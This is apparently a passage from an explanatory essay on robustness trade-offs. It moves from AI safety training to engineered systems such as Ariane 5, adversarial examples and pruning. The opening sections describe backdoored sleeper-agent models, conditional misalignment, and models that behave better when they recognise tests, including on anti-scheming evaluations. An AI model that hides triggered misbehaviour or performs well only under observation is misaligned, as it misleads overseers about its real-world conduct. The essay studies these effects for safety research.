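In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

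As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt that contains the trigger and on 10% of prompts that merely resemble it. The trainers don't know the trigger, so they find failures only on the prompts that resemble it. Training can eliminate those failures by removing the behaviour altogether, or by making it depend more precisely on the real trigger. Either way, the model passes the trainers' tests.

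In the second case, the model misbehaves less often overall than it did before training, and no more often when the trigger appears. By the strict definition, the protection has not carried over, but the training has done no net harm. The danger is that developers will trust the model more. Similarly, models with catastrophic overfitting had excellent results against the training attack but also had a weakness that the attack did not reveal.

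Hubinger and colleagues planted their triggers on purpose, but similar triggers can arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user. These models can start misbehaving on unrelated subjects. Developers might try to correct this by adding good examples to the fine-tuning data or training on good examples afterwards.

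Both remedies made the models look safe on standard questions. GPT-4o misbehaved on less than 0.4% of those questions after fine-tuning on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. The rate was 22.3% when the prompts resembled the coding examples. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code.

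Dubiński and colleagues think the remedies can still be worthwhile because they usually reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present. The remaining failures came from the earlier bad data, and the good examples hid some of them.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, its score overstates how well it will behave in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and never classifies real use as a test. The table compares two ways training could lower its measured misbehaviour rate from 16% to 2%.

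| Model | Tests it recognises, % | Misbehaviour in tests, % | Misbehaviour in use, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| After training, behaviour improved | 20 | 2 | 2.5 |
| After training, only recognition improved | 90 | 2 | 20 |

The two trained models have identical test results, but one is eight times as likely to misbehave in use.

This problem complicates one of the main attempts to train models against *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers or users would not accept. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting, then tested them in situations unlike those used in training. Covert misbehaviour became rarer but did not disappear. However, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested,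 and this made them behave better, so part of the improvement may not carry over to actual use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) also cites evidence that anti-scheming training only partly stops models from changing their behaviour under oversight.

Researchers can try to tell whether a model has genuinely improved or is only recognising tests by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* describes an analysis by Anthropic of a model that almost never misbehaved in tests but often identified them as tests. When the researchers suppressed the relevant activations, the model misbehaved more. According to the paper, this suggests that the model's good results came from recognising the tests, not from genuine improvement.

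An increase alone doesn't establish that. In the table above, fully suppressing recognition would raise misbehaviour in all three models, even the one that had really improved, where it would rise from 2% to 2.5%. Comparing the trained and untrained models with recognition suppressed in both is more informative. The trained models would then misbehave 2.5% or 20% of the time, against 20% for the untrained model. Suppressing other activations by the same amount would help show that the intervention had not simply damaged the model.

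A less invasive approach is to measure directly whether the model recognises that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes *unprompted* recognition, in which the model mentions on its own that it may be in a test, from *prompted* recognition, in which researchers ask it to tell tests from records of real use. Prompted recognition shows whether a model can tell them apart, but not whether it does so, or acts on the judgement, during an ordinary test. The case study adds that recognition matters less when the task itself causes it and the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would suspect a test there too.

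Chen and colleagues guarded against the problem in their joint experiments by rejecting any trained version that showed more signs of recognising the audit than the untrained model did. The untrained models scored almost exactly 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. But the scale relied on what a model wrote, so it could have missed unexpressed recognition. Anthropic had the same difficulty in its own audits, where it chose its main cases from conversations in which the model never mentioned being tested. It concluded that this was far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

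## How learned systems differ from engineered ones

The engineers' thesis is about systems that people design part by part, such as aircraft and power grids. Developers of a learned system choose the network, the data and the training objective, and training determines the rest. Some consequences of this difference make net harm more likely in learned systems, and others make it less likely. Several of these consequences have been argued for but not measured.

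### Limits that nobody wrote down

Bridge engineers write down the loads a bridge must carry, so anyone can tell in advance whether a lorry is too heavy. A trained network also works only within a certain range of conditions, but nobody writes that range down, so developers have to find it by testing.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much an image classifier accepts. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class, such as "cat". They repeated this many times and calculated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied:

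$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along direction $j$. If the images vary equally in three directions, $d$ is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, $d$ is about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The set of real photographs of one class had a dimension $d$ of about 10, while the set of images that an ordinary network confidently classified as that class had a dimension of about 3,060. CLIP, a model that pairs images with text, matched as wide a range of images to a string of random letters as to "a photo of a bedroom".

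The method may account for some of this width, because images that needed only a small adjustment still vary in much the same way as their starting noise did. But it matters that a small adjustment is enough, because if the accepted images extend in almost every direction, any photograph is probably close to one that the network would confidently misclassify.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of inputs, though even the most robust accepted far more than a person would. Limits that nobody wrote down therefore make novel failures more likely and harder to foresee. They are not evidence that training for robustness does net harm, since the least robust networks accepted the widest ranges.

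### An unstated assumption in Ariane 5

Written specifications can also leave out what matters. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). Engineers had taken the unit's design and nearly all its software from the older Ariane 4.

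The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the unit's computer shut down. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory.

The calculation had no purpose after lift-off. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. They used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

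An engineered system can therefore also have implicit limits, but its engineers can search for them directly. The Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software and checking the range of values each variable could take. Nobody can do the same for a large network by reading its weights, because no single weight corresponds to an assumption such as "horizontal velocity stays low". Certificates like those for the Atari agents replace part of that check, but only for very small changes.

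### Barriers and shared weights

Zhou and colleagues argue that organisms depend on barriers that keep a failure from spreading, much as a fuse cuts off one circuit and leaves the rest of the house with power. Bacteria have cell walls, mammals regulate their temperature, and cells under heat stress make proteins that refold damaged ones before the damage spreads.

Safeguards designed for one kind of failure can make another worse. Ariane 5 carried two identical measuring units, one active and one on standby. If the software in one unit detected any error, it had to shut down that unit's processor so that the other unit could take over. This works well against random hardware faults, which rarely affect both units at once. But both units ran the same software on the same trajectory, so the same error shut down both, first the standby and then the active unit about 0.05 seconds later. The main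 computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

The Board concluded that the decision to shut down the processor finally proved fatal. The hardware was working, and the units could have kept sending their best estimates. As with the cockpit door, the protection itself caused the harm. A shutdown meant to protect against random faults turned an error in a useless calculation into the loss of the rocket.

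*Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gershenson, 2019) distinguishes redundancy, where a system has several copies of the same element, from degeneracy, where different elements perform the same function. A standby unit with independently written software might have survived.

Most neural networks have few barriers, because the same weights process every input. Suppose a network produces a single number $f$, and a small training step corrects its output on input A. To a first approximation, the output on another input B changes by

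$$\Delta f(B) \approx \frac{\nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B)}{\|\nabla f(A)\|^2}\;\Delta f(A)$$

where $\nabla f$ lists how strongly the output depends on each weight. In a model with two weights, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, this list is simply the input itself. If A is $(1, 1)$, raising its output by 1 raises the output for $(1, 0)$ by a half, lowers the output for $(-1, 0)$ by a half, and leaves the output for $(1, -1)$ unchanged.

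Shared weights can therefore produce carry-over, net harm or neither, depending on how the two inputs are related. The forest model rules out such side effects, but shared weights make both good and bad ones more likely in a learned system. This fits experiments in which adversarial training protected image classifiers against attacks they had not trained on, and others in which safety training made language models refuse harmless requests. But none of those experiments compared a network divided into separate modules with an otherwise identical undivided one, so the role of shared weights remains a hypothesis.

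### When the budget can grow

The forester faces a trade-off because she has a limited amount of firebreak. If a learned system's developers can add data or enlarge the network, protecting the system against one disturbance doesn't have to make it more vulnerable to another.

Theory suggests that data is often the scarce resource. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, analysed a simple problem with two classes and $d$ noisy features. If a classifier needs $n_0$ examples for reasonable ordinary accuracy, the number it needs to withstand ℓ∞ attacks of size ε grows in proportion to

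$$n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in the lower limit. With many features, robustness therefore takes far more examples than accuracy does. Carmon and colleagues proved that the extra examples do not need labels. An ordinary classifier trained on the first $n_0$ can label the rest well enough, even though it makes mistakes.

They applied the same idea to CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled images and used it to guess labels for another 500,000 small photographs. They then trained a second network on the whole collection using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when its answer changes within the permitted range. In a similar experiment on images of digits, using true labels instead of guessed ones improved robustness by at most one percentage point, so most of the benefit came from the extra images.

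Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues went much further in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), training their largest network on 500 million samples, most of them artificially generated. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

| Training | Undisturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 45.8 |
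| TRADES | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| TRADES with 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| TRADES with 500 million samples and a larger network | 93.7 | 73.7 |

From the second row onwards, both kinds of accuracy rose together. The last network was tested with AutoAttack, a demanding standard test, so a weaker attack is unlikely to explain its higher score. Robust networks were still less accurate on undisturbed images than a network trained without attacks. When Carmon and colleagues trained one that way on the same unlabelled images, it scored 96.4% on undisturbed images and 0% under attack.

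Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this growth could continue. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss with a formula. For ideal training images, it reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training data grow, but $E$ remains. On this formula, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best network had used a little over $10^{21}$.

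Part of the limit on measured robustness comes from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. In 727 of them, the attack had changed the picture so much that it no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. People would have scored about 90% on the full test. With those 727 images removed, the network scored 79.5% and people about 96.5%. The human study was small, but it suggests that a network can be closer to human robustness than one would judge from its score.

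More data and larger networks should therefore make net harm less likely where too little data or too small a network causes it, but they would not help where the limit comes from Bode's integral or from Tramèr and Boneh's pair of conflicting attacks.

The accuracies in the table also measure performance only against the attack that the networks trained on. Robustness to expected and unexpected changes usually rose together in *OODRobustBench*, so additional data probably helps with both. But nobody appears to have directly measured whether the net harm under a disturbance such as fog shrinks as adversarial training scales up.

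### Removing weights from a robot's controller

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that pruning, which permanently sets some of a network's weights to zero, does not make reinforcement-learning agents less robust to an adversary who can alter their observations by a limited amount. This suggests that extra weights do not protect these agents the way extra firebreaks protect a forest.

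Their theorem concerns the difference between an agent's return without an attack and its return under the worst one. That difference cannot exceed a constant times the size of the attack times

$$\tilde{L} = \prod_{\ell}\min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\;\sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\,\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\}$$

The product has one factor for each layer of the network, which measures the overall size of that layer's weights $W_\ell$. The full formula also includes a constant for each layer, which pruning does not change. Setting a weight to zero never increases these factors, so pruning cannot weaken the guarantee.

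However, the guarantee can improve while the agent becomes less robust. Suppose a small controller copies an observation $s$ into two internal units and combines them with weights of 1 and −0.9, so the output is $0.1s$. If pruning removes the second weight, the output becomes $s$, and a disturbance to the observation has ten times as much effect. Yet $\tilde{L}$ falls from about 1.90 to 1.41, which improves the guarantee. The paper's title therefore claims more than the theorem proves.

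The experiments give more direct evidence. Pedley and colleagues pruned the controllers of three simulated robots during training and tested them under four attacks. At the best pruning levels, returns under attack were 1.1 to 1.6 times those of a hardened but unpruned controller. Hopper's robustness improved until about 40% of its weights were pruned. HalfCheetah kept its ordinary performance with up to about 70% pruned, but the robustness of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, collapsed beyond 50%. The results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each best level based on the agents' performance.

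Moderate pruning thus improved robustness. Unlike an extra firebreak, an extra weight can amplify a disturbance. Network size is therefore a poor measure of spare protection, and additional data is a stronger argument for larger budgets. All four attacks kept their changes to observations within the same limit, so the study does not show how pruning affects novel failures.

### Reserves for the unknown

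Engineers often build in more strength than their forecast requires. If they expect a beam to carry 10 tonnes and design it to hold 15, it has a *safety factor* of 1.5. The extra strength helps against an overloaded lorry, weak steel or a calculation error, even if the engineers foresaw none of them, because each reduces the same margin between the load and what the beam can hold.

*Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates a similar reserve in the model forest. When the forester stops short of the maximum yield, many trees near the dangerous corner form a checkerboard, each surrounded by empty cells. A fire there burns only one tree, and a single misplaced tree connects only a few others.

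A reserve protects only against problems that draw on it. The supplier of Ariane 5's measuring unit tested it under harsher physical conditions than engineers expected in flight, but this did not help when a number was too large for the software to handle. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was wrong for horizontal velocity.

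The developers did not protect all seven partly because the unit's computer was supposed to use at most 80% of its capacity, and each extra check would have used some of it. Like the forester, they put their limited protection where they expected trouble. The spare capacity was a reserve against one kind of problem, but keeping it free left the rocket exposed to another.

The usual training objectives are the average loss and the worst loss over a chosen set of disturbances. Neither includes an explicit safety margin for other disturbances, so any protection against them is a by-product. If a cue helps only under disturbances absent from training, the objective does not reward the network for continuing to use it.

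Trainers can give a system a safety margin by training it against more than they expect it to face, but strengthening the expected attack doesn't reliably add margin the way thickening a beam does. In Kang and colleagues' tests, image classifiers trained against stronger ℓ∞ attacks eventually did worse against unforeseen ones. OpenAI's robot hand did better in reality when its training simulations varied the physics more widely. Training on more varied conditions therefore seems a better way to add margin than training against stronger attacks, though these experiments used very different systems and neither tested a safety factor directly.

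Learned systems have no deliberate reserve, which makes novel failures more likely. The missing reserve causes net harm only if hardening removes protection that the unhardened system had by accident. The weakness of hardened classifiers to fog fits this case, but nobody has measured how often it occurs.

### Fragility without a designer

Evolution lies between engineering and machine learning because it produces organisms with specialised parts, but without an engineer's specification. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents the combination of robustness and fragility as inevitable in complex systems, whether engineered or evolved.

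Simulations by Zhou and colleagues show that the pattern can arise without a designer. They began with 1,000 randomly planted forests. In each generation, every forest had two offspring, and on average one cell in one of them changed at random between tree and empty. A forest died if a fire left trees on less than 40% of its cells, and the best of the rest filled the available places. Random changes and selection produced straight firebreaks around the areas where sparks were common.

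The tortoises were selected on all possible sparks and kept firebreaks against the rare ones that killed the hares, which were selected on a single spark. But between these disasters, the hares outcompeted the tortoises. Zhou and colleagues reserved 50 places for each type, and the tortoises usually had only those 50 while the hares filled nearly all the rest. When the researchers removed the reserved places, one type took over completely within about ten generations, before either had evolved much, and if that type was the hares, it later died out.

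A similar process could affect learned systems. If developers repeatedly keep whichever version does best on recent tests, they may remove protection against failures that those tests rarely include. This is only an analogy, because training adjusts all the weights together and does not select among random changes. Still, the simulations suggest that slower change could help, because it lets a system's design reflect many sparks instead of just the latest one. In a variant, Zhou and colleagues replaced the tortoises with forests that faced single sparks, like the hares, but mutated slowly. The results were similar, although the slow forests took longer to develop firebreaks.

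Because the trade-off is built into the model, the simulations cannot show how common such fragility is in real organisms or networks.

### Repair after a surprise

When an engineered system fails, investigators can often find the cause and change the design. The Board recovered both of Ariane 5's measuring units, read their memory and reproduced the failure in simulation. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's response, promised action on all 14 of the Board's recommendations. Engineers would turn off the alignment calculation after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, and test the unit on real trajectories. They would also re-examine all the other flight software and make successive tests overlap, so that one test might catch what another had missed.

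These measures addressed the particular error and the assumptions behind it. Retraining a network usually addresses only the examples its developers have collected. KataGo, for example, learned to resist the cyclic attacks it trained on but still lost to variants. Nobody could locate the faulty calculation in the network, so nobody could correct it directly. Retraining is faster, however, because developers can add examples of a new failure and update every copy of the system. If hardening does more harm than good under some disturbance, they can therefore correct it sooner, as long as the first failure is survivable and someone notices it.

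A system can also adapt while in use, as OpenAI's robot hand did when a joint stopped working. Gershenson argues that prediction is worthwhile when a problem stays the same, but that a system needs to adapt when the problem keeps changing. His main example is city traffic. The number of waiting cars differs every time a light turns green, so he recommends traffic lights that adjust on every cycle. He also notes that a system must be robust enough to survive while it adapts. For example, a rocket that breaks up within seconds has no time to adapt.

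Adapting to disturbances can also make a system more fragile. Gershenson describes the immune system as one that benefits from disturbances, because exposure to infections trains it. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* uses a mathematical model to study the effects of this training as it continues into old age. Memory cells tuned to past infections gradually replace the unspecialised cells that could respond to new ones. The system becomes more robust to common infections but more fragile to rare ones, even though none of its parts is defective.

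A learned system that keeps training on its latest failures could narrow in the same way. The simulated runner from *Adversarial Policies* narrowed when it retrained against a single adversary, but less when its training also included a normal opponent. Retraining on a new failure is therefore less likely to do net harm if the data also includes conditions the system already handles well.
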